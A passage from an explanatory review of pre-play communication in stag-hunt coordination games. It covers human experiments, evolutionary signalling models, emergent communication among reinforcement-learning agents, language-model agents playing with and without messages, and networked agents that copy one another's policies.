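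Charness tested the objection with students in Barcelona and got a very different result. One member of each pair marked an intended action on a written message, and then both chose. The three games were Aumann's, the variant with a threshold of two-thirds, and another with a threshold of five-sixths. Across all three, both partners hunted stag 86% of the time with messages and 16% without. With messages, the rate was between 84% and 88% in each game, so the size of the risk made little difference.

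The table shows how often pairs reached the better equilibrium. It includes two follow-ups in which Charness borrowed the other experimenters' payoffs.

| Experiment | Who announces | Confidence needed to hunt stag | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | One | 80% | 0% | 53% |
| Cooper and colleagues | Both | 80% | 0% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues, Cooper's payoffs | Both | 80% | 2% | 70% |
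| Clark and colleagues, Aumann-type payoffs | Both | 87.5% | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness, Aumann's payoffs | One | 87.5% | 17% | 86% |
| Charness, Clark's Aumann-type payoffs | One | 87.5% | – | 84% |
| Charness, Cooper's payoffs | One | 80% | – | 72% |

### Why the results differ

Charness got 84% with the same payoffs that had produced 18.5% for Clark and colleagues, so the payoffs don't explain the gap between Manchester and Barcelona. The order of events doesn't explain it either, because participants in both places announced their intentions before choosing. Charness suggests that people may find it harder to judge honesty when two announcements arrive together. Conflicting announcements can't be the whole explanation, though, because three-quarters of the Manchester pairs who had both announced stag didn't both play it.

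A written message might feel more like a promise than a choice on a screen does, so Charness tested the same written messages in a prisoner's dilemma. Participants promised to cooperate 71 times but kept the promise only 7 times, so writing alone did not bind them. Ellingsen, Östling and Wengström studied one-way messages in eight one-shot games (*How does communication affect beliefs in one-shot games with complete information?*) and found that people used them both to coordinate and to deceive.

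The two groups of students may have had different expectations of each other. Hunting stag is the better choice only if the partner is at least 87.5% likely to hunt it too, so a modest difference in trust can decide the outcome. In Charness's Barcelona sessions with Aumann's exact payoffs, 79 of the 89 people who announced stag (89%) hunted it, which was just enough to make stag the better response to an announcement. In Manchester, just under half of the players hunted stag after both partners had announced it, so hare was the better response there, and each pattern could sustain itself.

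Charness also tested Farrell's point about timing by making the speaker choose an action before writing the message. The listener could not see that action, so in theory the order should not have mattered. But pairs in these sessions reached the stag equilibrium only 38% of the time. Two of the six groups hunted stag almost always, two soon settled on hare, and two were still mixed after ten rounds. Treating each group as one observation, Charness found a significant difference from the sessions where the message came first, but not from those without messages. Six groups are too few to rule out a small benefit over having no messages.

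Even when players have no reason to lie, announcements may not lead them to the better equilibrium. Clark and colleagues tried a third game in which a hare hunter gets 900 if the partner hunts hare and 700 if the partner hunts stag. A hare hunter now has no reason to announce stag, so the message is self-signalling. Pairs who agreed on stag kept the agreement 18 times out of 25, but only about half of all announcements were for stag, and most play settled on hare. The stag equilibrium paid 1,000, not much more than the 900 from the hare equilibrium. Clark and colleagues calculated that, given how others behaved, announcing stag would have been worthwhile only if the hare equilibrium had paid less than about 850.

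In *Communication increases cooperation among students in a coordination game*, Hallers-Haalboom, De Jaegher and colleagues (2025) re-examined the effect of communication in the stag hunt because some earlier studies had linked talking with better outcomes without directly controlling who could talk.

### Larger groups

With more people, everyone has more announcements to weigh and more partners who might let them down. Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, studied groups of nine. Each player chose an effort level from 1 to 7, and in their "minimum game" the reward depended on the lowest effort in the group:

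$$\text{earnings} = \$0.60 + \$0.20 \times \text{lowest effort} - \$0.10 \times \text{own effort}.$$

Each player earns $1.30 if all nine choose 7, and $0.70 if all choose 1. Someone who chooses 7 when another player chooses 1 gets $0.10. Any number is an equilibrium if all nine choose it. In sessions with messages, each player sent a number from 1 to 7 before each of the eight rounds, and everyone saw how many players had sent each number.

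About 80% of players chose 7 in the first round, with or without messages. That is far too few for a group of nine, because all eight of a player's partners would then choose 7 only about 17% of the time. In three of the four sessions without messages, someone chose 1 in the first round and the others quickly lowered their effort.

By the end, most players were choosing 7 in six of the eight sessions with messages and in none of the four without. A majority is a lenient standard, since one cautious player can lower everyone's reward, but players also earned more with messages, averaging about $7.60 over the eight rounds compared with $4.44 without. Players in one group earned the maximum of $10.40 each.

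The other two sessions with messages went badly, with effort falling to the lowest level in one and settling around 4 and 5 in the other. Many players in these sessions announced 7 and then chose something lower, while some honestly announced 1. Announcements can lose their meaning once enough people fail to act on them. Average earnings in one session with messages were only $3.90, less than in any session without them.

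Blume and Ortmann also tested a "median game", in which the reward depends on the group's middle choice, so one cautious player does little harm. Most players ended at the efficient level in seven of the eight sessions with messages and in two of the eight without.

The two games differ in the incentive to exaggerate. A player who plans to choose 4 in the median game earns $1.05 if the median is 5 but $0.85 if it is 7, and so has no reason to persuade the others to choose 7. In the minimum game, a player with the same plan loses nothing if all the others choose 7. Messages are therefore self-signalling in the median game but not in the minimum game, yet they helped in both. This is evidence against the strongest form of Aumann's objection, in which an announcement that isn't self-signalling has no effect.

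### The secret handshake

Messages can also help in populations that don't reason about one another's motives, as in evolutionary models, where strategies that earn more become more common. Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, considers a population stuck in a poor equilibrium and introduces a few mutants who can send a new signal without reducing their payoffs. In the stag hunt, these mutants hunt stag with anyone who sends the signal and hare with everyone else.

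The mutants get 7 against the original hare hunters, the same as the hare hunters get among themselves, and 9 with each other. They never do worse than the original population and sometimes do better, so they spread. This *secret handshake* removes the risk that normally keeps hunters from trying for the stag, because the mutants hunt stag only with partners who will do the same.

The danger is that others may copy the signal and hunt hare anyway. Let $x$ be the share of honest signallers and $y$ the share of imitators, with the original hare hunters making up the rest. If everyone is equally likely to meet anyone, the average payoffs are:

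$$\begin{aligned}
\text{original hare hunters:}\quad & 7\\
\text{honest signallers:}\quad & 7 + 2x - 7y\\
\text{imitators:}\quad & 7 + x
\end{aligned}$$

Honest signallers earn more than imitators only if $x > 7y$, so more than seven-eighths of those who send the signal must be honest. This is the same threshold as before, because a hunter who sees the signal is in the same position as one who hears "I will hunt stag". If imitators appear after the honest signallers are well established, they earn less and die out. If they make up more than an eighth of the signallers, they drive out the honest ones, and the signal no longer shows who will hunt stag. The population then goes back to hunting hares until a new signal appears.

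The handshake therefore needs a signal that hare hunters are not already using. It also seems to need two changes at once, a new signal and a new way of responding to it. Man (2012), in *Efficiency and stochastic stability in normal form games*, follows Robson's approach but assumes that such double mutations are an order of magnitude rarer than single ones. The changes can also happen separately, because a new response to a signal that nobody sends does not lower a player's payoff. Blume and Ortmann cite a result by Kim and Sobel that, in two-player games where both players do best at the same outcome, the efficient outcome is the only stable one under a simple process of gradual adjustment.

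Whether an imitator benefits from copying the signal depends on the same feature of the payoffs as Aumann's objection. In Cooper's game, an imitator gets 800 from any partner, so sending the signal gains it nothing. In Clark and colleagues' third game, an imitator gets 700 from an honest signaller instead of the 900 that two hare hunters each get together, so copying the signal lowers its payoff. In a prisoner's dilemma, imitators always earn more than honest signallers, so a handshake can start a period of cooperation but can't sustain it once imitators appear.

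## Trained agents and language models that can send each other messages

The students in Manchester and Barcelona shared a language before the experiments began. Agents that learn from rewards usually don't, so they have to learn what messages mean and how to act at the same time. Language models are a third case, because they have learned what "stag" means before the game starts.

### Two ways to add a channel

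*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) presents two early designs for teams whose members share the same reward but each see only part of the situation. One design, *reinforced inter-agent learning* (RIAL), treats a message as an extra action. At each step an agent chooses something to do and a symbol to send, and it keeps value estimates for both kinds of choice. The other agents receive the symbol as part of their input at the next step. Sending a symbol earns nothing directly, so the sender learns that it was worthwhile only if a listener reacts in a way that raises the team's reward.

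This makes it hard for communication to get started. If the sender happens to send a useful symbol before the listener has learned how to respond to it, the sender gets no reward and becomes less likely to send that symbol again.

The other design, *differentiable inter-agent learning* (DIAL), gives the sender more detailed feedback. Neural networks learn from *gradients*, which show how a small change to each number in the network would change its error. During training, DIAL connects the sender's output directly to the listener's input and lets the message be any real number. Gradients can then pass from the listener back to the sender, showing how to change the message to reduce the listener's error. After training, the agents round their messages to 0 or 1. Foerster and colleagues add noise to the channel during training, which pushes the messages into two well-separated groups, so rounding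 loses little information.

DIAL requires joint training because gradients pass through both the sender's and the listener's networks. It also requires shared interests because it changes the sender's network to make the listener's estimates more accurate, which would work against a sender that gains by misleading the listener.

Foerster and colleagues tested both designs on a riddle about prisoners who visit a room one at a time and can communicate only through a light switch. Any visitor may announce that everyone has been in the room, which frees all the prisoners if true and kills them if false. With three prisoners, both designs learned the best strategy within 5,000 games. With four, the most successful agents used DIAL and shared a single network. RIAL agents with separate networks, the closest to independent learners, did no better than agents that couldn't communicate.

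### Agreeing on what messages mean

Garrido-Merchán illustrates the difficulty with a small game. A sender sees whether the world is in state A or state B, which are equally likely. A receiver who can't see the state chooses an action, and both get 1 if the action matches the state and 0 otherwise. Without messages they average 0.5, but if the sender can send one of two symbols, they can get 1 every time.

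Let $x$ be the probability that the sender uses the first symbol in state A, minus the probability that it does so in state B. Let $y$ be the probability that the receiver chooses action A after the first symbol, minus the probability that it does so after the second. The average payoff is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,xy.$$

In the babbling equilibrium, $x$ and $y$ are both zero, and neither agent can raise the payoff by changing its own value alone. Garrido-Merchán argues that when training ends with an unused channel, it has converged to the wrong equilibrium, so a larger channel won't help.

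In this game learners can escape babbling fairly easily. If $x$ and $y$ become slightly positive by chance, each gives the other agent a reason to increase its own value, so both grow. Escaping is harder when rewards are noisy, or when the algorithm rewards agents for acting randomly to keep them exploring. Foerster and colleagues analyse a related game in which either message earns the sender an average of zero until the listener has learned to use it. DIAL can still learn there because its gradients also depend on what the listener saw and did, so the good and bad outcomes don't cancel out.

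The agents also have to settle on the same language. The payoff is 1 if $x$ and $y$ are both 1, and also if they are both −1, which is the same language with the symbols swapped. A sender that has learned one version and a receiver that has learned the other get 0, which is less than the 0.5 they would get without messages. If each language emerges in half of all training runs, senders and receivers paired at random from different runs will average 0.5, so the messages give them no benefit. Choosing a language is a pure coordination problem, like choosing between the two identical cafés, and agents must solve it before messages can help them with anything else.

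Differing interests limit how much information agents can convey, even in a shared language. Garrido-Merchán recounts a 1982 result by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel about a sender who sees a number between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to that number, but the sender wants the action to be higher by $b$. In equilibrium, the sender can only indicate which of $N$ intervals contains the number, and $N$ must satisfy $2bN(N-1) < 1$. When $b$ is 0.05, there can be up to three intervals. When $b$ is 0.25 or more, there is only one, so the message carries no information however many symbols are available.

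In these examples the sender knows a fact that the receiver doesn't. In a stag hunt, the useful information is the sender's plan, which the receiver can often guess from past behaviour. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, gave pairs of learning agents a message channel and had them play the same game every round. The agents didn't learn to communicate under any of the payoff tables the researchers tried, including the battle of the sexes. When the agents' interests partly overlapped, each settled on a single action. In the prisoner's dilemma, each ended up with 1, the payoff for mutual defection.

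Lowe and colleagues suggest that adapting to a partner's habits is easier than learning a language. The same explanation would apply to a stag hunt, although none of the standard games they report is one. Once both agents hunt hare every time, announcing "hare" tells the other agent nothing new, and neither has learned what announcing "stag" would mean.

### Testing whether messages matter

To make partners harder to predict, Lowe and colleagues then drew new payoffs at random for each round. The messages now seemed to mean something, because an agent's message helped to predict its next action. The researchers call this *positive signalling* and distinguish it from *positive listening*, in which a message changes what the receiver does.

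To check whether the agents listened to messages, they trained other agents and replaced each message with a random one before delivery. These agents could not have learned to communicate, since none of their messages arrived. The table gives the results for games with two actions per player. The middle column shows how much an agent's message reveals about its own next action, where zero means it reveals nothing.

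| How the agents trained | Link between message and sender's action | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Normal channel | 0.20 | 1.43 |
| Messages replaced at random | 0.20 | 1.42 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.17 | 1.39 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 1.41 |

The link between agents' messages and their actions was just as strong when no message got through, but it nearly disappeared when separate networks produced the messages and actions. In the normal design, the same network layers feed both outputs. Those layers learn to group situations by which action is best, so the messages end up grouped that way too. Someone who looked only at the senders would mistake this pattern for agents announcing their plans.

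Lowe and colleagues also measured how much a listener's action probabilities changed when they substituted each possible message and held the rest of its input fixed. Changing the message had almost no effect in 89% of the games with two actions and in 99.9% of those with eight.

To test whether communication helps, Lowe and colleagues recommend training one set of agents with a channel and another without it, then comparing their rewards. Switching off the channel after training is a less reliable test. Neural networks often perform badly on unfamiliar input, so agents may do worse without messages even if the messages carried no information.

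They treat a higher reward with the channel as sufficient evidence of communication, but Garrido-Merchán doesn't, because the agents might have coordinated better by other means. The distinction matters in games with several equilibria, where two training runs can reach different equilibria by chance. A convincing comparison therefore needs many runs, and preferably a third set of agents trained with scrambled messages.

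### Paying agents for influence

If learners tend to ignore messages, one remedy is to reward the speaker for being heard. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add a bonus that depends on how much a message changes what the listeners do. For a message $m$ it is

$$c = \sum_{j} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(a_j \mid m, s_j)\ \big\|\ p(a_j \mid s_j)\,\big].$$

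Here $p(a_j \mid m, s_j)$ gives listener $j$'s action probabilities after it receives message $m$, and $p(a_j \mid s_j)$ gives their average over the messages the speaker might have sent. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two distributions differ, and is zero if they are the same. Suppose a speaker uses two messages equally often, and its partner hunts stag 90% of the time after one and 10% of the time after the other. The average is 50%, and the bonus is about 0.37 for either message. If the partner ignores messages, the bonus is always zero.

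Only the part of the network that chooses messages receives this bonus. The part that chooses actions learns from the task's ordinary rewards, so a listener has a reason to respond to messages only if doing so helps it. Jaques and colleagues therefore expected influential messages to be useful.

They tested the idea in two apple-harvesting games, where agents can do well individually by being selfish but do better as a group by cooperating. Agents with the bonus learned faster and earned more as a group for most of the training. In one of the games, Cleanup, the best results came from training the message output on the bonus alone, with no reward from the task. Agents without the bonus showed almost no sign of using messages to coordinate.

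Listeners were selective, and a speaker's influence was above its own average in fewer than 10% of time steps. Across 100 combinations of settings and random starting points, agents that were more open to influence tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in the other game, Harvest. Jaques and colleagues note that their agents met repeatedly, so a speaker that sent unreliable messages would lose its influence. They caution that this may not hold in one-shot encounters.

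The bonus doesn't remove the babbling equilibrium. As Garrido-Merchán points out, if the listener ignores all messages, none of them has any influence, so the speaker still has no reason to prefer one to another. The bonus only makes learning less likely to end there. It also doesn't favour stag over hare. In the example above, the speaker earns the same 0.37 whether its message moves the partner towards stag or towards hare. An influence bonus may therefore help agents develop a language without leading them to use it to reach the better equilibrium.

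### Language models in the stag hunt

Researchers can explain a game to a language model in a prompt and ask it for a message or an action. The model has already learned language from a large body of text. In most of these experiments, its network doesn't change during the game, so it doesn't learn the way the trained agents do. It can respond to earlier rounds listed in its prompt, but it starts the next game with no memory of them. The experiments therefore test whether messages change how models play, but provide little evidence about whether messages help agents learn.

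*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) used a stag hunt with four players. Each gets 10 points if all four hunt stag. Otherwise the stag hunters get nothing, and anyone who hunts hare gets 3. If the others decide independently, stag is the better choice when each of them is more than 67% likely to choose it. The players were four models from different developers (Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek), and each game lasted three rounds. They played one version without communicating and another in which each first broadcast a single word to the group.

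The cooperation rate was 0% without messages and 96.7% with them. In groups of two pairs, each pair from the same model family, the cooperation rate rose from 52.2% to 100% with messages, and the average score over three rounds rose from 17.9 to the maximum of 30. The models quickly settled on an obvious word, "stag", which made up 73% of messages in cooperative rounds. Agents in the earlier experiments had to invent such a signal.

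The effect is strikingly large, but the prompts differed in more than the message channel. Models in the communication version were told to send a word that would help them coordinate with the others. They were also told to consider, before choosing an action, whether the words showed an intention to cooperate or might be a trick. Models in the other version received neither instruction. Some of the improvement may therefore come from being told to think about coordinating. A version with the same instructions but meaningless words would help separate the effect of the instructions from that of the messages.

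The game also lacks the incentive to lie that is central to Aumann's objection. A hare hunter gets 3 points whatever the others do, so gains nothing by falsely announcing "stag". Cooper and colleagues' version shares this feature, and two-way messages also worked very well for people in that game.

Madmoun and Lahlou found that messages could lower payoffs in a public goods game, where players contribute tokens to a shared pot and can pay to punish one another. They multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it among four players, so each token contributed returned 0.4 to the contributor. Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered the average payoff from 184 to 128, which the researchers attribute to exploitation and punishment. When they multiplied the pot by 4 instead, contributors got every token back, and messages raised both contributions and payoffs. They also report that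 their findings held for more advanced models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, but they tested those models on this easier version of the public goods game and not on the stag hunt.

### Does the content of the message matter?

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, ran a larger experiment with four small open models. Across the full design, 19,200 pairs each played ten rounds of one of four games, including a stag hunt, with or without a one-sentence message before each round. The prompts gave the payoffs but not the name of the game, so the name "stag hunt" couldn't prompt the standard advice.

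The main measure was how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next. Averaged over all games, messages reduced this rate from 63.8% to 18.9%. Both players also chose the cooperative action more often, and payoffs rose. In the stag hunt, Qwen's switching rate fell from 93% to 10%, while Falcon's hardly changed (25.1% to 24.6%). Gemma switched more often with messages than without them when the prompt presented the stag hunt as a social or team situation.

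These results are limited evidence about risky coordination, because the better equilibrium in this stag hunt is also the risk-dominant one. Two stag hunters get 5 each and two hare hunters get 1 each. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 3. Stag is therefore the better choice whenever the partner is more than one-third likely to hunt it. Qwen had a different difficulty without messages, as most of its agents alternated between the two actions in every round, even in a game where one action was always better. Lorè and colleagues say that a simple tendency not to repeat the previous answer could explain this. Messages may have helped mainly by breaking that pattern.

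They also ran a test much like the one by Lowe and colleagues, replacing the partner's message with irrelevant text in rounds the models had already played and recalculating the probability of each action. For Qwen, the real message reduced expected switching by 13 percentage points compared with no message. Irrelevant text reduced it by 7 points, but increased it by 8 when presented as the partner's words, so the content clearly mattered. For Falcon, plain irrelevant text reduced switching by 4.8 points, about as much as a real message did (4.4 points). Researchers who compare messages only with silence can therefore attribute to the content an effect that any extra text would have had.

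### Liars and hidden messages

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) extended the four-player stag hunt to five rounds. When every player was an ordinary model, with none set up to lie, all four hunted stag in 77% of rounds. Individual models chose stag 98% of the time in the first round but only 85% in the last.

The researchers then replaced one player with a program that always broadcast "stag" and always hunted hare, so the group could no longer catch a stag. The other three players chose stag 98% of the time in the first round and 43% in the second. They averaged 1.5 points a round over all five rounds, half of what they would have earned by always hunting hare. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually gave up on stag for good after the program first misled them, while Qwen and Llama usually kept returning to it and earned only 0.45 points a round.

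Some models did not rely on the messages even in the first round, before anyone had broken a promise. In one line-up, GPT-4o chose hare in that round in 8 of 13 games. In one of these games, all the players had announced "stag", but GPT-4o wrote in its reasoning that differences in capitalisation might be a sign of uncertainty.

El Mir and colleagues also limited which messages each model could see. In a ring, each model saw the words of its two neighbours. In a star, one central model saw everyone's words, and the others saw only the central model's word. Some models received an explanation of what they could and couldn't see, while others weren't told that their view was limited. The table shows how often all four hunted stag.

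| Messages each player sees | Told what they can see | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 70% | 100% |
| Two neighbours' (ring) | 5% | 100% |
| Central player's only (star) | 0% | 80% |

The researchers conclude that the models failed because they worried about players they couldn't hear, not because they lacked information. In the ring, models that weren't told about the missing messages cooperated every time, which supports part of this conclusion. But the prompts differed in other ways. The one that explained the missing messages also told models to consider what unseen players might have said and included the question "Is it safe to cooperate?", while the other left out the number of players. Even when everyone could see every message, success was 30 points lower with the explanation, so wording alone had a large effect.

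This study had no condition without messages, so it can't show how much messages helped these models. Most of the models in the four-player stag hunts date from 2024 (Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the main exception), and newer models may behave differently.

### Choosing a convention as well as sharing information

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DICE*, argue that designers of language-model teams usually decide what the models will share but not which way of working together they should settle on. For example, one model might divide a task into parts while another expects to debate the whole task, though either approach could work if both adopted it. They prove that a team that keeps settling on the wrong one of two equilibria can keep losing reward at a steady rate, and they conclude that richer communication is neither necessary nor sufficient for stable coordination.

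The proposed remedy is to add some randomness to each agent's choices so that only one equilibrium remains, provided the agents don't affect one another too strongly. One version learns which prompts to give the models without changing the models themselves, and the other trains the models further. On six reasoning and planning benchmarks, they scored an average of 4.3 and 8.5 percentage points higher, respectively, than comparable methods.

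Having only one equilibrium doesn't ensure that it is a good one. Consider a simple rule of this type for Aumann's stag hunt, in which each hunter chooses stag with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(8p-7)/\tau}}.$$

The term $8p - 7$ is the payoff advantage of stag when the partner hunts stag with probability $p$, and $\tau$ sets the amount of randomness. At $\tau = 3$ there is exactly one solution, in which each hunter chooses stag only about 12% of the time.

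## How networked agents copy policies from their neighbours

In the experiments so far, listeners had to work out what a message meant or whether to believe it. The networked agents in Benjamin and Abate's simulations avoid the problem of interpreting messages by sending each other whole policies. The original 2023 algorithm stores each policy as a table. All the agents have the same states and actions, so any agent can use another's table unchanged. Each agent sends its policy with a score that estimates the policy's return.

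A hunter who hears "I will hunt stag" and acts on it catches nothing if the speaker goes after hares. When a networked agent broadcasts a policy, by contrast, its neighbours can use that policy even if the sender switches to a neighbour's policy a moment later. They do have to trust the policy's reported score. Benjamin and Abate acknowledge that faulty or hostile agents could spread false information this way, and leave open how much of it would upset an equilibrium.

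### One iteration, step by step

The agents learn in one continuous run, starting each iteration from the positions where they ended the last one. They repeat the following steps 200 or 400 times.

Each agent first follows its current policy for a while (500 steps on an 8×8 grid), recording its state, action, reward, next state and next action at each step. It then estimates the policy's Q-function from these records, using the update rule from the first section with a step size of 0.1.

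It then improves the policy. For each state $s$, it chooses the action probabilities $u$ that maximise

$$\sum_a u(a)\,Q(s,a) \;-\; \frac{1}{2\eta}\sum_a \big(u(a)-\pi(a\mid s)\big)^2.$$

The first sum favours actions with high estimated returns. The second penalises large departures from the old policy $\pi$, and $\eta$ controls the strength of the penalty. Suppose an agent chooses equally often between two actions with estimated returns of 7.5 and 4.5. At $\eta = 0.01$, the value used in the experiments, the probability of choosing the better action rises only from 50% to 51.5%.

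All the agents follow their new policies for a further 100 steps in the 2023 experiments, and each adds up its own discounted rewards to get its policy's score, $\sigma$. Stopping there does little harm, because with $\gamma = 0.9$ later rewards would add almost nothing. Luck is a bigger problem, because the score depends on where the agent starts. In the earlier example of two targets six steps apart, where agents at the more popular target get 0.6 a step, an agent that is already there and stays scores about 6. Another with exactly the same policy scores about 3.2 if it has to walk over from the other target. The score also depends on what everyone else was doing at the time, so it may be a poor guide to how the policy would do if the whole population adopted it.

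Each agent now broadcasts its policy and score to its neighbours. It then chooses one policy from its own and those it has received, and adopts it along with its score. This exchange is a *communication round*. All the agents then take one step on the grid. Most of the experiments have one round per iteration. With more than one round, agents pass on scores they did not measure themselves.

An agent replaces its own policy with the copied one instead of averaging the two. If one policy leads to the northern target and the other to the southern, an agent following a blend might go back and forth between them.

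### The adoption rule

An agent $i$ adopts the policy of agent $j$ with probability

$$\Pr(i \text{ adopts } j) = \frac{e^{\sigma_j/\tau}}{\sum_x e^{\sigma_x/\tau}},$$

where the sum runs over $i$ and all its neighbours, and $\tau$ is the *adoption temperature*. The table shows what this means for an agent choosing between three policies.

| Temperature | Score 2.0 | Score 2.5 | Score 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
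| 0.1 | under 0.01% | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| 1 | 19% | 31% | 51% |
| 100 | 33.2% | 33.3% | 33.5% |

Only the differences between scores matter, so scores of 7.0, 7.5 and 8.0 would give the same probabilities. Rewards in these simulations lie between 0 and 1, which means no score can exceed 10. At a temperature of 100, an agent is therefore at most about 10% more likely to choose the best possible policy than the worst.

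Benjamin and Abate raise the temperature during training. In a 200-iteration run, it starts at $10^{-16}$ and increases tenfold every ten iterations until it reaches 10,000. At iteration 140 it is only 0.01, so an agent is about 150 times as likely to choose a policy as one that scores 0.05 lower. From iteration 171 it is at least 100, and agents choose almost at random.

They argue that favouring the highest scores speeds up learning at first, but that near an equilibrium a poor policy with a lucky score could spread through the population. Choosing more randomly makes that less likely. The agents also learned with the temperature fixed at 100, though less well.

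Copying also makes agents more alike, even when they choose at random. If two neighbours have different policies and each picks one of the two by tossing a coin, they end up with the same policy half the time. In a coordination game, this agreement can be valuable in itself. A low temperature makes it more likely that they agree on the policy with the higher score.

### Who can hear whom

The *communication network* consists of the links between agents that can exchange messages. In the simulations, two agents are linked if they are within a certain distance of each other, the *broadcast radius*. Benjamin and Abate express this radius as a fraction of the grid's diagonal, so at 1.0 every agent is linked to every other. The links change as the agents move. In other applications, they might depend on battery strength or on which agents are switched on.

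On an 8×8 grid, a radius of 0.2 reaches about two cells. The main experiments put 250 agents on the grid. If they were evenly spread, an agent near the middle would have more than 30 neighbours and could choose among their policies in a single round.

The radius matters more once the agents have gathered. In the target task, the targets are in the four corners, and neighbouring corners are about 0.71 of the diagonal apart. If the radius is smaller than that, a group at one corner can't exchange policies directly with a group at another. Agents in between would have to pass the policies along over several rounds or carry them by moving between iterations.

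If the links stay fixed and the temperature is close to zero, the policy with the highest score spreads one link further in each round. It reaches everyone in at most as many rounds as the network's *diameter*, the number of links between the two agents that are furthest apart. In a chain of five agents, the diameter is four.

### Independent and central-agent learning as special cases

With no communication rounds, each agent keeps the policy it has just computed, and the algorithm becomes independent learning.

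To get central-agent learning, you replace the estimated returns with fixed scores and give one agent the highest score. You then set the temperature close to zero and allow enough rounds for that agent's policy to reach everyone. The others always end up with the same agent's policy, however well it performs. In their experiments, Benjamin and Abate skip the exchange and send this agent's policy directly to the others.

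The central agent's policy may be poor because each update depends partly on chance. Agents sample actions from their policies, so even those that start with the same policy collect different experiences, some more informative than others. Benjamin and Abate (2025) point out in *Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control* that the central agent's update will be of average quality in expectation, and everyone has to use it. A networked population produces many updates at once and can select from them.

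The potential advantage of copying is large. If the quality of 250 updates followed a bell curve, the best would on average be nearly three standard deviations above the mean. Noisy scores and limited communication would reduce this advantage.

However, a central server could gain the same advantage by collecting all 250 policies with their scores and sending out the best one. The networked agents do this themselves when every agent can receive policies from every other and the temperature is close to zero. A server could also pool all the agents' experience to compute a single, better update. The central-agent baseline does neither. If networked agents beat this baseline, it is probably because they choose between many updates.

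### Getting the algorithm to learn in practice

The original theoretical algorithm uses each piece of experience once and then discards it. Its convergence guarantee also requires extremely small step sizes. For an 8×8 grid with five actions and $\gamma = 0.9$, the formula in the 2023 paper caps the first step size at about 0.00000003, while the experiments use 0.1.

To make learning feasible, Benjamin and Abate added an *experience-replay buffer*, which stores an agent's recent experience so the agent can learn from it repeatedly. On the 8×8 grid, each agent stores 500 transitions, shuffles them and goes through the full set 100 times. This gives it 50,000 updates from 500 steps.

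Repetition helps because information about a reward reaches earlier states gradually. Suppose an agent walks six steps to a target and gets a reward only on arrival. If it learns from those six transitions once, in order, only its estimate for the last step reflects the reward. The second pass improves its estimate for the fifth step, and later passes continue back to the first. Shuffling the transitions also reduces the bias that comes from learning from consecutive steps, which tend to resemble each other.

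The agents empty their buffers after every iteration, so they always learn from experience with their current policies. Independent, central-agent and networked learners all use the buffer in the experiments. When Benjamin and Abate removed it, none of the three improved noticeably in 400 iterations. However, the theoretical guarantees no longer apply when the agents use the buffer.

### Neural networks in place of tables

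A table of Q-values for five actions has 320 entries on an 8×8 grid and 50,000 on a 100×100 grid, and an agent learns nothing about a cell until it has been there. If the policy also depends on how the population is spread out, there are far too many possible distributions for a table to be workable. *Networked Communication for Mean-Field Games with Function Approximation and Empirical Mean-Field Estimation* (Benjamin and Abate, 2026) therefore replaces the tables with neural networks, and agents broadcast their networks' parameters together with the score.

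In an earlier version of that paper (Benjamin and Abate, 2024), the network for the 100×100 grid has 200 inputs, one for each row and one for each column, and two hidden layers of 128 units. It has about 43,000 parameters, so the messages are not much shorter than a table would be. The benefit of a network is that it generalises, so experience in one cell also changes its estimates for others.

The agent chooses actions with a rule of the same form as the adoption rule, taking action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{Q(o,a)/\tau_q}$, where $o$ is what the agent observes and $\tau_q$ is a separate temperature, set to 0.03. A policy based only on the latest estimate of $Q$ could change sharply from one iteration to the next. *Online mirror descent* steadies the policy by using the sum of all the estimates so far, but neural networks are hard to sum.

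The *Munchausen* update gets the same effect from a single network by building the previous policy into the training target. For each recorded transition, the agent moves $Q(o,a)$ towards

$$T = r + \tau_q \ln \pi(a\mid o) + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a'\mid o')\big[Q(o',a') - \tau_q \ln \pi(a'\mid o')\big].$$

Here $o'$ is the next observation, and $\pi$ and the $Q$ on the right come from a copy of the network that stays fixed while the agent trains. The unusual term is $\tau_q \ln \pi(a\mid o)$, which the algorithm keeps at or above −1. It is zero for an action that the previous policy always chose and about −0.14 for one that it chose 1% of the time.

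To see why this works, write the new $Q$ as $q + \tau_q \ln \pi_{\text{old}}$, where $q$ is the rest of the estimate. The new policy is then

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid o) \;\propto\; e^{Q(o,a)/\tau_q} = \pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid o)\; e^{q(o,a)/\tau_q}.$$

Each iteration multiplies the old policy by a factor that depends on the new estimate. Over many iterations these factors combine into the exponential of the sum of the estimates, which is what online mirror descent requires.

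Scoring and copying work as before, but with less data. Each agent collects 50 transitions per iteration, makes 50 training updates on random batches of 32, and scores its policy over 20 steps, which carry 88% of the weight in the discounted return. The adoption temperature rises steadily from 0.001 to 1, so agents still favour better policies at the end. In the published pseudocode, agents follow their old policies while scoring, but this seems to be a mistake, since the text describes scoring the new ones.

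### Pooling head counts

In the cluster and target tasks, an agent's policy can depend on its own position alone. In other tasks, it helps to know the mean field, which is how the agents are distributed across the grid. One of the 2026 tasks, for example, includes a "shark" that heads for the most crowded cell. Agents that can see only part of the grid can't observe the mean field directly, so they use a second kind of message to estimate it.

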